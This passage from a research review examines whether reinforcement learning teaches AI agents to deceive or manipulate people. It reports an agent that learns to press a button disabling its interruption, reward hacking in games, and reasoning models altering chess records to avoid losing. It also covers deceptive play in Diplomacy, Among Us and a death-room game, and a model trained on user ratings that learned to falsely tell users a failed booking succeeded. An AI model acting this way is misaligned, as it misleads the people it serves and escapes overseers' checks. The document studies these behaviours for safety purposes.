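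Most of the improvement came on questions the starting model could already answer if given enough attempts. On a difficult graph-colouring task, ProRL succeeded on the first attempt 96 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for the starting model, but both reached 100 percent with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting legs, ProRL scored 28 percent on the first attempt and the starting model 4 percent, but after 1,024 attempts the starting model was ahead, with 40 percent to ProRL's 30. The first version of ProRL kept its lead on three other tasks through the largest number of attempts shown. Wu and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to combine skills that were unreliable separately, or to put its answers in a form the verifier accepted.

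Chen and colleagues argue that a falling pass@256 can hide gains on new problems. A model that solves a problem once in eight training rollouts would almost certainly solve it at least once in 256, so further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256 but can make the model's answers less varied, which can cause losses on problems it could already solve. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight rollouts, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. Every rollout used in this training was a failure, so the gain came from making the sampled mistakes less likely.

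They also tracked problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts, and found that some became solvable during ordinary reinforcement. This may not reflect a new ability, since a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem would fail all 256 attempts 77 percent of the time. Their own training method concentrates on problems with few or no successes. It raised pass@256 from 53.3 to 63.3 percent on a 30-problem competition, a gain of three problems, but raised it by less than half a percentage point on the other three benchmarks.

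Yang studied where gains on the first attempt come from by comparing 20 released models with the models they had started from. He separated three possible sources: answering before a token limit, being right once finished, and solving problems that the other model got wrong in all eight attempts. The last added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the reinforced model had solved, just five remained in that group after further sampling and reading. But all the starting models had already learned to write long chains of reasoning, so the result may not apply to a model fresh from pretraining. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also supports the narrower view, attributing gains in arithmetic to changes in the distribution of outputs and not to the model's internal representations of errors.

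The best evidence that reinforcement can teach new abilities comes from experiments that control what a model has learned beforehand. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes work by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which models first learned individual functions such as f and g without seeing the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement could then teach them to combine the functions. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) used invented biographies to separate recalling facts from reading new ones in a prompt. Reinforcement produced strategies that used both skills, but only if the model had already mastered each.

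Rewarding a model for separate skills is often not enough to teach it to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on tasks that combine operations improved composition more than training on the operations separately. This suggests that a model rewarded separately for research and persuasive writing would not necessarily learn to combine them to deceive, but that an environment that rewards the combination could teach it to.

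The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that a common class of algorithms cannot make progress if the starting model never produces a correct answer. It also reports that reinforcement may lead to new behaviour near the limit of what the model can do. A language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so "never" in practice means too rarely to appear in the available samples.

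### Why the narrower view still allows deception

Even if reinforcement only concentrates existing abilities, it can make a strategy that involves humans common if the pretrained model already uses it occasionally. If inventing an approval were like graph colouring, training could raise the rate at which the model does it on the first attempt from 12 to 96 percent without adding any ability as measured by pass@2,048 (whether at least one of 2,048 attempts succeeds). The model would then usually tell a lie that it had previously told only occasionally.

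Wu and colleagues' largest tests also allow so many attempts that they would usually count even a very rare strategy as something the starting model can do. A strategy with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would appear at least once in 16,384 attempts about 81 percent of the time. A test with 256 attempts would miss it 97 percent of the time. Training over many updates can still find such a strategy. In experiments with simulated users, for example, models learned manipulation from ordinary random sampling.

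Mathematics is an imperfect guide to social strategies in other ways. A successful excuse is easier to find than the solution to a difficult problem, because many differently worded excuses can persuade the same person, while the problem may have a single answer and need a long chain of exact steps. But the reward for excuses is noisier, because people differ and can become suspicious after one failed attempt, while a mathematical verifier always grades the same answer the same way.

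### Practice in the real world

A further objection is that reinforcement learning would struggle to find plans for gaining power in the real world. An agent trained by reinforcement starts with useless plans and improves them by seeing what happens. It can practise millions of games of chess because a computer can simulate chess exactly, but nobody has an equally accurate simulator of companies, governments and human relationships. On this view, an agent could learn effective real-world plans only with an enormously expensive simulator or by practising on real people, and its early attempts would be too clumsy to succeed.

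The argument is strong for agents that start with no knowledge, but much of its first step doesn't apply to pretrained models. To predict text well, a model has to learn regularities in how people respond to requests, how offices approve purchases and how frauds work, so its first email to an administrator is already plausible. Reinforcement then has to select among workable plans, which takes far less practice than inventing them, and a simulated conversation partner can easily provide some of that practice.

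However, pretraining gives no feedback on whether a particular plan works. The model may have learned from fiction, in which frauds succeed more often than they would in a real office, and a simulated administrator may accept excuses that a real one would reject. Errors also accumulate over long plans. If each of 20 dependent steps works 90 percent of the time, the whole plan works only about 12 percent of the time. In the real world, its result may also not be known for months. The objection therefore still mostly applies to a long campaign to gain institutional power, but it applies much less to a single false email, which only one reader needs to believe and which can earn its reward within minutes.

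## What agents trained from scratch did in games and gridworlds

Between the 1990s and 2022, researchers used games and gridworlds to find out what programs with no prior knowledge would discover. These experiments are a poor guide to the abilities of current systems, but they show how the available actions shape the strategies agents learn.

### An off switch and a box

In one of the gridworlds that Leike and colleagues built, the agent crosses a warehouse through a narrow corridor. In half of the episodes, one tile in the corridor interrupts the agent and holds it there, losing a point per step, until the episode ends after 100 steps. A button elsewhere in the grid disables the interruption. The designers wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption, and therefore leaves the button alone.

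The reward favours pressing the button. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the grid, gives the direct route as 8 steps and the detour over the button as 12. The goal is worth 50 points, less one for each step. The direct route therefore earns 42 if the agent gets through, but −100 if it doesn't, for an average of −29, while the detour always earns 38.

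Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms for a million steps each. A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, which picks the action with the highest estimated value, did not. The results differed because of how the code handles interruptions. When the tile holds the agent in place, the program replaces its chosen move, left, with a move up. Leike and colleagues had Rainbow learn from the replacement move, so the failures never lowered its estimate for moving left, and it valued the corridor as if interruptions never happened.

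In another grid, a box stands between the agent and the goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, and earns 45 points. A path two steps longer pushes the box sideways and earns 43. A second score, which the agent never receives, subtracts 10 for the corner, which leaves the shortest path with 35 and the longer one with 43. Neither algorithm learned to account for where the box ended up.

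Leike and colleagues expected this failure, since neither algorithm has any means of pursuing something outside its reward. The button is more interesting, because pressing it resembles the tendency to stay in operation that instrumental convergence predicts. A2C arrived at it with four movement actions and no concept of being switched off. In the story behind the grid, the interruptions protect warehouse workers, but the program leaves the workers out, so the agent could not have talked one of them into letting it through. (*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) has since put language models into text versions of these grids.)

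### Six stages of hide-and-seek

A richer simulator gave agents much more to discover. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) had two teams of agents play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Each agent could move, grab the nearest object and lock an object in place. During the first 40 percent of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored. At every step after that, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. Neither team gained or lost points for touching objects.

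The teams learned by playing against each other, so each team's discoveries gave the other new problems to solve. At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last stage, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers were climbing a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building a shelter.

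Agents can ride a box, or "box surf", because the program lets them push themselves along even when they aren't touching the ground. If an agent is holding the box underneath it, the box moves too. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, wrote in its announcement that there were strategies "we did not know our environment supported". According to a summary by Packt Hub, hiders also used a flaw in the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

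In one variant of the game, the seekers earned points by collecting food and the hiders lost points when they did. Before play began, the hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to fence off the food instead. The hiders could restrict the seekers only by physical means, because no agent in the game could send a message. They could not have bargained with the seekers or misled them about where the food was.

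### Points from the wrong place

Researchers can use a commercial video game's score as a ready-made reward, but the score may not measure what they care about. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that steered a boat in the racing game *CoastRunners*. Players score by hitting targets along the course, not by making progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20 percent more on average than human players.

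DeepMind (2020) treats the case as a failure of *reward shaping*, the practice of giving an agent smaller rewards on the way to a goal to make learning easier. Shaping can change which policy is best. One way to prevent this is to subtract as many points for moving backward as the agent gained for moving forward, so that going in a circle earns nothing.

*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes an agent that scored by triggering a bug in *Q\*bert*, an Atari game about hopping between platforms. Circling in *CoastRunners*, by contrast, was within the game's rules. The *Q\*bert* agent used joystick movements and was trained on the game's score. Its training method, an *evolution strategy*, makes 798 randomly altered copies of a network, has each copy play the game, and moves the network toward the 50 highest-scoring copies. It does not follow a policy gradient.

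The agent completed the first level and then jumped between platforms, seemingly at random. The platforms began to blink and the score rose to nearly a million, but the game did not advance to the second level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why this happened. The trick was unreliable, since the same network got a low score in 22 of 30 test games that began slightly differently.

A second *Q\*bert* agent waited for an enemy to come next to it, then jumped off the platform, and the enemy jumped after it and died. The agent lost a life, but the kill earned enough points for a new one, so it kept repeating this. The enemy was only following a fixed rule in the program, though a person watching might call this luring.

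### Faults outside the game

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of this kind from researchers who evolve programs through random variation and selection. The stories were chosen from 90 submissions, so they are good evidence of what can happen but not of how often it does.

In one story from a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, students entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by choosing an extremely distant square early on. The opposing programs tried to expand their stored copy of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

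The researcher Charles Ofria was studying small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. His system tested every new mutant in an isolated environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test always supplied the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then varied the inputs to match the normal environment. The programs now performed the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time, so a program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing. He solved the problem by comparing each program's copying rate with those of its ancestors as the experiment ran.

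An automatic test determined which programs survived. Ofria was confused for a while, but his confusion played no part in the selection, so it would be misleading to say that the programs deceived him.

In these cases, the agents' strategies were limited by the program as it actually ran, including its faults, rather than by the rules as its designers understood them. The rules of tic-tac-toe, for example, do not cover an opponent's memory, so a designer's list of intended actions is a poor guide to what training can find. But even a faulty program limits what an agent can do, and the bug in *Q\*bert* gave the agent points but no way to write to the researchers.

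### Bluffing without human examples

Agents trained from scratch can also have social strategies, though none of the agents so far had a human opponent. One example is Pluribus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook that plays six-player Texas hold'em. On its turn it can fold, match the current bet or raise it, and it learns from the chips it wins and loses. According to Facebook (2019), Pluribus learned to win through self-play, with no examples or guidance on strategy. Noam Brown, one of its two developers, explained in Kotaku Australia that it began by playing completely randomly and went on to play trillions of hands against itself. Its learning method, counterfactual regret minimization, also makes choices more frequent when they would have won more, though it is not a policy gradient.

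Pluribus played 10,000 hands of poker against professionals, five at a time from a group of 13, and came out ahead. Carnegie Mellon University's report includes a hand that Pluribus won with a massive bluff.

Stratego is a board game in which each player has 40 pieces and can see where the opponent's pieces are, but not what they are. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) trained an agent called DeepNash entirely by self-play. Its actions were placing and moving pieces, and its reward came from the result of the game. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players on an online platform. Perolat and colleagues analyze several of its abilities, including bluffing, which a player can do by advancing a weak piece as if it were a strong one.

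Both games have hidden information and an opponent who must act without it, which is enough to make bluffing worthwhile. Suppose a poker pot holds 100 chips. Anna is equally likely to have a winning or a losing hand, and only she knows which she has. She can bet 100 chips or check, which means they compare hands immediately. If she bets, Ben can match the bet or fold and give up the pot.

Anna always bets with a winning hand, and she also bets with a share b of her losing hands. If Ben folds whenever she bets, she wins 100 with every winning hand and every bluff, for an average of 50 + 50b. If he always calls, she wins 200 with every winning hand and loses 100 on every bluff, for an average of 100 − 50b.

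| How often Anna bluffs with a losing hand | Ben always folds | Ben always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 50 | 100 |
| Half the time | 75 | 75 |
| Always | 100 | 50 |

If Anna never bluffs, Ben can learn to fold to every bet, which leaves her with 50. If she always bluffs, he can learn to call every bet, and she gets 50 again. If she bluffs half the time, she gets 75 whatever he does. Choosing between actions at random with fixed probabilities is called a *mixed strategy*. If Ben also calls half of her bets, her bluffs win 100 as often as they lose 100, so she gains nothing by bluffing more or less. Neither player can then do better by changing only their own strategy, which makes this a *Nash equilibrium*.

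A gridworld built by Leike and colleagues contains a simple version of the same problem. The agent chooses between two boxes, and an opposing program predicts its choice from earlier ones and puts the reward in the other box. A2C learned to choose at random, which is the best an agent can do against such an opponent.

Finding the right probabilities through self-play can be difficult. If Anna bluffs too often, Ben learns to call. Anna then learns to stop bluffing, Ben learns to fold, and the cycle can repeat. DeepNash avoids this by penalizing each player for moving away from a reference policy. Once play settles, it makes the settled policy the new reference.

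Bluffing easily met the four conditions for reinforcement. Betting on a losing hand takes a single action, so a random player does it often. It works whenever the opponent folds, and the player wins the chips immediately. Pluribus and DeepNash trained only against themselves, but their bluffs also worked on people, because bluffing depends on what the opponent cannot see, not on human psychology. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy also gives the best guaranteed result against any opponent. That guarantee does not extend to six-player poker, so the evidence that Pluribus's strategy works there comes from its results.

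### Why a bluff is not an argument

A bluff that makes a professional fold is a human-involving strategy, since it changes what a person does. But an agent that can bluff may not be able to persuade someone in words, because a bluff can work without the opponent believing anything false. At the equilibrium in the example, one in three of Anna's bets is a bluff. Ben doesn't know which hand she has, but he can know that frequency exactly and still gain nothing by calling. Calling wins him 200 one time in three and loses him 100 the other two times, so on average he breaks even, as he would by folding. An agent that invents its owner's approval, however, succeeds only if the administrator believes the approval is real, or at least likely enough to act on.

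Anna would gain little by telling Ben that she had a winning hand. If that made him fold more often, she would also say it with every losing hand, and he would learn to ignore it. A bet is harder to ignore because she loses 100 chips if he calls a bluff. The agent and the administrator, by contrast, share some of the same goals. Most requests for access are legitimate, and an administrator who ignored them all would do the job badly. The administrator therefore has reason to read them, which gives a false request a chance of working.

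The meaning of a bet also comes from the rules, which Pluribus could learn by playing, whereas the meaning of a sentence comes from a language that people shared before the game began. Baker and colleagues cite research in which agents trained together developed ways to communicate, but a human administrator would not understand a code that agents developed among themselves. Pluribus could bet as if a weak hand were strong, but it had no way to speak, so it could not have told its opponents anything about its cards in words.

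### When a strategy does not appear

The main advantage of a closed simulator is that researchers can change one feature, train again and compare the results. When Baker and colleagues used one hider and one seeker, the agents went through all six stages of hide-and-seek with randomly placed walls, but only two without them. This is good evidence that the walls made the later strategies possible or easier to find.

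A strategy's failure to appear is harder to interpret. Training with batches of 8,000 or 16,000 never reached the stage where hiders lock the ramps away, although training with larger batches did in the same game. Box surfing would also have been missed if training had stopped after 300 million games. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the strategy space is "inherently bounded" and think agents are unlikely to get past the sixth stage, but they had also expected the fourth stage to be the last.

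If the program leaves out a strategy, further training provides no evidence about whether agents would learn that strategy. Leike and colleagues omitted problems involving several agents because these were harder to specify as gridworlds, so the absence of persuasion from their results reflects their choice of problems. A game can provide evidence about persuasion only if an agent can use sentences and another player can respond to their meaning.

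## Pretrained models playing the same kinds of game

Pretrained language models have since played games of bluffing and alliance in ordinary sentences, against opponents who understand them. A program still fixes the rules and decides who wins, so these games come closest to a controlled test of what outside knowledge adds. But a language model that lies in a game differs from Pluribus in three ways: it has more actions because it can write anything, it has learned from pretraining how people lie, and its developers may also have reinforced it for winning. A comparison can isolate one of these differences only if the other two stay the same, and few studies do this.

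### Lies on a menu

Pan and colleagues' 2023 benchmark, MACHIAVELLI, consists of 134 text adventures. The player reads a scene and picks an action from a list, which may include lying to someone or gaining money or influence. Labels on the actions let researchers measure how often a player deceives or harms other characters and how much power it gains.

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares several players on ten of the games. One is an agent trained by reinforcement learning for 50,000 steps on each game. Another is LLaMA 2 7B, a small language model given only a prompt with the scene, the actions and a list of achievements to aim for. In the table, points are a percentage of those available, and the other scores are relative to an agent that chooses at random.

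| Player | Points | Power | Deception | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reinforced agent | 29.7 | 164 | 142 | 167 |
| Reinforced agent with a penalty for harm | 27.7 | 106 | 98 | 105 |
| Prompted language model | 12.8 | 101 | 107 | 100 |

The language model scored lower for deception and power than the reinforcement-learning agent, but it earned barely more game points than random choice. It had not worked out how to play, so its low scores are weak evidence of what a more capable model would do. The scores also add up actions over a whole playthrough, so an agent that keeps the story going longer has more chances to lie.

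The penalty is a better comparison because it changes the training but keeps the actions and the pretraining the same. During training, a classifier predicted which actions were harmful, and the program lowered their estimated value. The agent's score fell by only two percentage points, while its deception fell to the level of random choice, so most of the extra lying was unnecessary for scoring well.

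An agent needs little knowledge of how to lie in these games, because the game's author has already written each lie and fixed its consequences. The agent only has to learn which menu options lead to points. The agent trained with reinforcement learning still has some prior knowledge, though, because it reads the scenes through a pretrained text encoder. The menus also affect the results. Mujtaba and colleagues found that agents steered away from killing tended to deceive more, probably because the games often offer a lie as the milder alternative.

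### Cicero's moves and Cicero's messages

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control European powers on the eve of the First World War. They negotiate in private and then submit their moves, and nothing forces them to keep a promise. Cicero, a program Meta introduced in 2022, negotiates in English. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) report in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* that Cicero scored more than twice the human average in an online league.

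Reinforcement learning trained the part of Cicero that chose moves, and that part did not read the messages. A language model wrote the messages to fit Cicero's planned moves. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this design kept reinforcement learning from directly controlling what Cicero wrote. Reinforcement learning could therefore improve Cicero's moves without directly making its messages more persuasive.

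Researchers disagree about whether Cicero deceived people. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) cites Park and colleagues (2024), who concluded that it did, even though its designers had trained it to be honest. Cicero's design is consistent with both views. Suppose Germany sincerely agrees to move to Sweden, then decides to defend against France instead and does not tell England. Wongkamjan and colleagues call this deception because it leaves England with a false belief, but they accept that Germany may not have intended to deceive. Carroll and colleagues use a definition that requires such an intention, so this case would not count.

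Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games in which Cicero filled the seats that people did not take. Before each round of negotiation, the human players entered their planned moves. Software compared these plans, the messages and the final moves. It recorded a broken commitment when a player promised a move and did not make it, and a successful persuasion when a player switched to a move that someone else had suggested.

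Cicero won 20 of the games. The software found broken commitments in 0.8 percent of its messages to people, compared with 1.5 percent of messages between people. Only about half of the cases it flagged were real, so these figures are rough. Cicero's attempts to persuade people succeeded 10.9 percent of the time, about half the rate between people. The players suspected 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1 percent of one another's. But they knew that a bot was playing, and they were poor at spotting lies, correctly identifying five of those that other people told them.

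Another experiment isolated the effect of the content of messages. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, three of the seven players could send messages. Some sent only messages about moves, and others sent random messages from old games. Sending relevant messages added 0.2 supply centres (the territories that decide the game), with a 95 percent interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. Relevant messages therefore contributed little to Cicero's success, at least against copies of itself, which rarely took each other's suggestions.

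Later language models can play Diplomacy without training on it. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) reports that even smaller models complete full games with negotiation, and that models betray their immediate neighbours more often than other players. In separate persuasion experiments on models, lies succeeded 11 percent of the time. These results show that a model can betray an ally in Diplomacy without reinforcement learning on the game, though its general training may still contribute. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) mentions an informal project whose organizers called OpenAI's o3 a "Master of Deception", though this was only their opinion.

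### Rewarding what listeners believe

Sarkar and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the messages themselves. They built a text version of *Among Us*, in which four crewmates do tasks in a set of rooms while one imposter tries to kill them. When somebody reports a body, the surviving players discuss what they saw and vote on whom to eject. The players were copies of a pretrained language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and they learned without examples of people playing.

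Before and after each message, the program prompted the surviving crewmates to say whom they would vote for, and recorded the probability each assigned to the real imposter. A crewmate's reward for speaking was the change in the sum of these probabilities. For example, if a message raised one listener's probability from 0.2 to 0.5 and another's from 0.3 to 0.6, the speaker earned 0.6. An imposter earned the negative of this change, so it gained by directing suspicion at somebody else.

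The full method roughly doubled the crewmates' win rate compared with reinforcement learning on the game's ordinary rewards. Training them to identify the imposter produced most of this gain, and the reward for speaking added relatively little. Even against imposters trained to beat them, the crewmates won between 51 and 56 percent of games.

The crewmates sometimes invented evidence to get the real imposter ejected. The reward measured only whether listeners moved toward the right answer, so a made-up sighting could be rewarded as much as a real one. Imposters learned to accuse other players, and sometimes succeeded. The untrained model had already done this, though less, which suggests that reinforcement amplified an existing strategy. But Sarkar and colleagues could not tell how many of the unsupported statements came from a small model's poor recall.

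In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of training. They used three games, including Werewolves, in which a majority tries to identify a hidden side through discussion and votes. A pretrained model, Qwen3-4B, first imitated turns from games that other models had won. It then learned from wins and losses through GRPO, with no reward for any particular kind of message. The model's pretraining and the games' actions stayed the same throughout.

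Qwen's win rate against Gemma-3-27B, a larger model, rose from 33 percent to 57 percent after imitation and 81 percent after reinforcement learning. On three similar games it had not trained on, its win rate was 39 percent before training, 40 percent after imitation and 54 percent after reinforcement learning. The improvement on new games was less reliable, since a second run of the same training finished at 38 percent.

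He and colleagues also separated the results by role and tested the model against an opponent it had never played. The figures below are win rates across all six games.

| Role | Opponent | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the hidden side | Gemma-3-27B | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Find the hidden side | New opponent | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Stay hidden | Gemma-3-27B | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
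| Stay hidden | New opponent | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Reinforcement learning made the model better at finding hidden players by about the same amount against both opponents. Its ability to stay hidden improved by 22.5 percentage points against Gemma but did not improve against the new opponent. A false alibi, unlike a bluff in poker, depends on what the listener finds plausible, so the model may have learned what Gemma in particular tends to overlook.

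Besides learning concealment, the trained agents tended to share information more openly, check claims against public evidence and coordinate their votes. However, He and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which wins and losses alone did not reliably teach social deduction. A model's abilities before reinforcement learning evidently matter here too. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), training on Werewolf began with imitation of expert human players, and it easily collapsed into reward hacking without this and other safeguards. Models that were too small struggled to follow long conversations.

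### When the rules allow lying

Impostors in *Among Us* have to deceive to survive, as *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes. A model that lies in this role is following the rules, and the other players know that somebody will lie. The game can measure how well a model deceives, but lying in the game is weak evidence that the model would deceive someone who expected honesty.

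Casey and colleagues designed a game in which no agent is assigned to deceive the others. Four agents choose among four rooms, three with food and one called the death room. An agent alone in a food room scores 2, two agents sharing one score 1 each, and an agent in the death room loses 1. Only one agent knows which room is the death room. It can get the highest score either by keeping this secret or by warning the others and arranging to have a food room to itself.

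Across 392 games with eight recent models, the informed agent behaved deceptively 73 percent of the time. The rate ranged from 6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100 percent for Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. This definition of deception is broad and includes staying silent while others head for the death room, as Grok often did. Claude Opus 5 proposed the death room to another agent in 90 percent of its games.

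When the researchers told all four agents that one of them knew the death room, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. However, the number of games with false statements about the rooms or an agent's own knowledge rose from 1 to 42, mostly because agents denied knowing anything. The researchers still told agents to maximize their scores and told the informed agent that its knowledge was secret, so a model may have treated deception as part of the game.

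The eight models differed in both pretraining and later training, so their rates cannot show which of these mattered. Casey and colleagues speculate that pretraining teaches models how deception works and that reinforcement may encourage it when it is rewarded. Deception brought little advantage in the main experiment, where the informed agent got a food room to itself in 91 percent of games, with little difference between honest and deceptive behaviour.

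They also tested an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, before and after additional honesty training, keeping the game and the pretrained model the same. Deception fell from 86 percent to 6 percent. A model can therefore learn about deception in pretraining and still rarely deceive. But in this version of the game, honesty also reduced the share of games in which the informed agent had a food room to itself from 80 to 37 percent, partly because the agents it warned could act faster than it did. Reinforcement on the game's score could therefore favour deception again.

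### Changing the record of a chess game

Cheating is against the rules of chess, which makes the game a useful contrast. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, in which language models with access to a computer played against Stockfish, a strong chess program. In a substantial fraction of trials, reasoning models including o1-preview, o3 and DeepSeek R1 altered the game's record or other files instead of accepting a loss. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried similar workarounds only after a hint that normal play would not succeed.

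Access to the files made cheating possible, but all the models had that access, so it does not explain why they behaved differently. The reasoning models had undergone more reinforcement learning, but they also differed from the others in pretraining and abilities. The effect of the hint shows that a model may be able to cheat even if it does not try to by default. None of this involved persuading or deceiving a person, so it is evidence about unintended actions in general.

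*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison in eight other settings. The researchers tested four pairs of open models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model exploited flaws in its task more often, by 32 to 170 percent. DeepSeek R1, one of the models in the chess study, did so 56 percent more often than the model it was trained from.

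The models in each pair had the same pretraining and faced the same tasks, although one pair also differed in another kind of preference training. The average increase was 301 percent in coding tasks and 43 percent elsewhere. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to the large share of coding in the models' training. The other settings included a customer-service job in which language models simulated the customers, and a model could improve its ratings by withholding the rating link from angry ones.

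## Reinforcement learning against simulated people

In the games, fixed rules decided who won. A developer can instead base the reward on a person's reaction and have a second language model play that person. The developer prompts the second model to act as a customer, patient or voter in a conversation with the model in training. At the end, the simulated person rates the conversation, accepts an offer or picks one product over another. The training program turns that reaction into a reward and adjusts the model. A false excuse that satisfies the simulated person can therefore earn reward, and all four conditions for reinforcement can hold without a real person.

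Some experiments use a similar feedback loop without training the model. In a 2025 study by Dogra and colleagues, a language model playing a lobbyist revised its wording after receiving feedback in its prompt. Its weights stayed the same, so the study shows what a model can do with feedback but doesn't show which behaviors reinforcement would make habitual.

### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

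An early version of the loop used a much smaller model. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had pairs of people divide a few books, hats and balls by typing messages. Each person had private values for the items, which added up to 10 points, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers collected 5,808 of these conversations and trained a network to imitate them. The network had no other pretraining, so everything it learned about bargaining came from this game.

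The researchers then made two copies of the network. One learned by reinforcement from the points it won, while the other stayed fixed and played the partner. When they updated both copies, the conversations drifted away from human language.

The resulting agents sometimes pretended to want things. In one conversation, two hats were worth 5 points each to the agent, and four books and a ball were worth nothing. It began by offering the ball in exchange for everything else. When the human partner refused, it gave up the books as if making a concession, kept the hats and scored 10 out of 10. Asking for the books implied that it valued them, though none of its messages was literally false.

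Lewis and colleagues write that their agents learned to deceive without anyone designing them to. However, they do not report how often the agents deceived before and after reinforcement, and people may have used the same tactic in the conversations that the network imitated. The agent in the example also planned its messages by simulating how the conversation might continue after each of ten candidates and choosing the one with the best expected score. The example therefore does not show how much of the deception came from reinforcement and how much from planning.

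The scores are more informative, because the researchers tested the agents on both the simulated partner and people.

| Agent | Score against simulated partner | Score against people | Deals with simulated partner | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 88% | 77% |
| With reinforcement | 7.1 | 4.3 | 90% | 67% |
| With reinforcement and planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 94% | 57% |

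Reinforcement learning made the agent much better at bargaining with its training partner and slightly worse at bargaining with people. The agents that pursued points tended to repeat the same demand in different words until the simulated partner gave in, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing. The agents also learned to begin a message with "I agree" and then make a counter-offer, which frustrated their human partners.

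### Training on a simulated thumbs-up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) applied the loop to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, open pretrained model that had already had safety training. They built four settings in which they expected user feedback to reward bad behaviour.

| Setting | Simulated user | What the model learned |
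|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Wants to continue a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | Reveals a political opinion | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which companies can collect from users for free. The simulated user rated the model's messages from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the model to make the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely, then collected new conversations from the updated model.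 In three of the settings, Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the user. In the advice setting, GPT-4o-mini played the user because Llama's reactions were not realistic enough.

The booking setting comes closest to the false email in the database example. The user asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket, and the model calls a booking tool, which returns an error that the user cannot see. Users tended to give low ratings when the model mentioned the error. During training, the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. It also learned to carry on as if it had never called the tool, or to cast doubt on the plan, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A real traveller would discover the lie at the airport, after the rating had gone into the training data.

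Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. The speed surprised Williams and colleagues, because KTO finds better replies only by random sampling and the starting model behaved acceptably apart from some of its advice and a tendency to agree with users about politics. They suggest that KTO is good at detecting how small changes to an acceptable reply raise its rating.

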